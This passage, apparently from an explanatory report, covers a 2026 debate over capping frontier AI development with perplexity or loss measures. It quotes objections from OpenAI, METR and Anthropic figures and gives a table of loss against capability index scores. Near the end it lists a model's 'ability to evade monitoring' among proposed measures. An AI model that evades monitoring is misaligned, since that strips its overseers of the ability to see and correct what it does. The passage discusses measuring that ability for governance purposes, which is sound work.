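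In the discussion collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. A METR employee doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure, but prefers a limit based on it to one based on computing power alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company can get around a limit on chips by improving its software, but a limit on perplexity would still apply.

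Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but it doesn't reflect what models gain from later reinforcement learning. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of his examples, which compare loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

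| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o1 hardly changed the loss but added 15.5 points to the score, about a year of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. A limit based on loss alone would therefore not have detected the shift to reasoning models, one of the clearest accelerations so far. GPT-4.5 would also have ranked as the most advanced of the four by loss, although it scored 12 points below o3. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss, and these figures suggest that it would have to rely heavily on them.

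Kaplan also objects that, in response to a limit, companies could change the loss figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. They might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict and which he thinks could be more dangerous. Because each company calculates loss with its own code, outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves.

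Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last would come closest to detecting an intelligence explosion, but Anthropic, METR and Cotra disagreed about it in November. Before making it a binding limit, companies would have to agree on a baseline and let someone else check the data.
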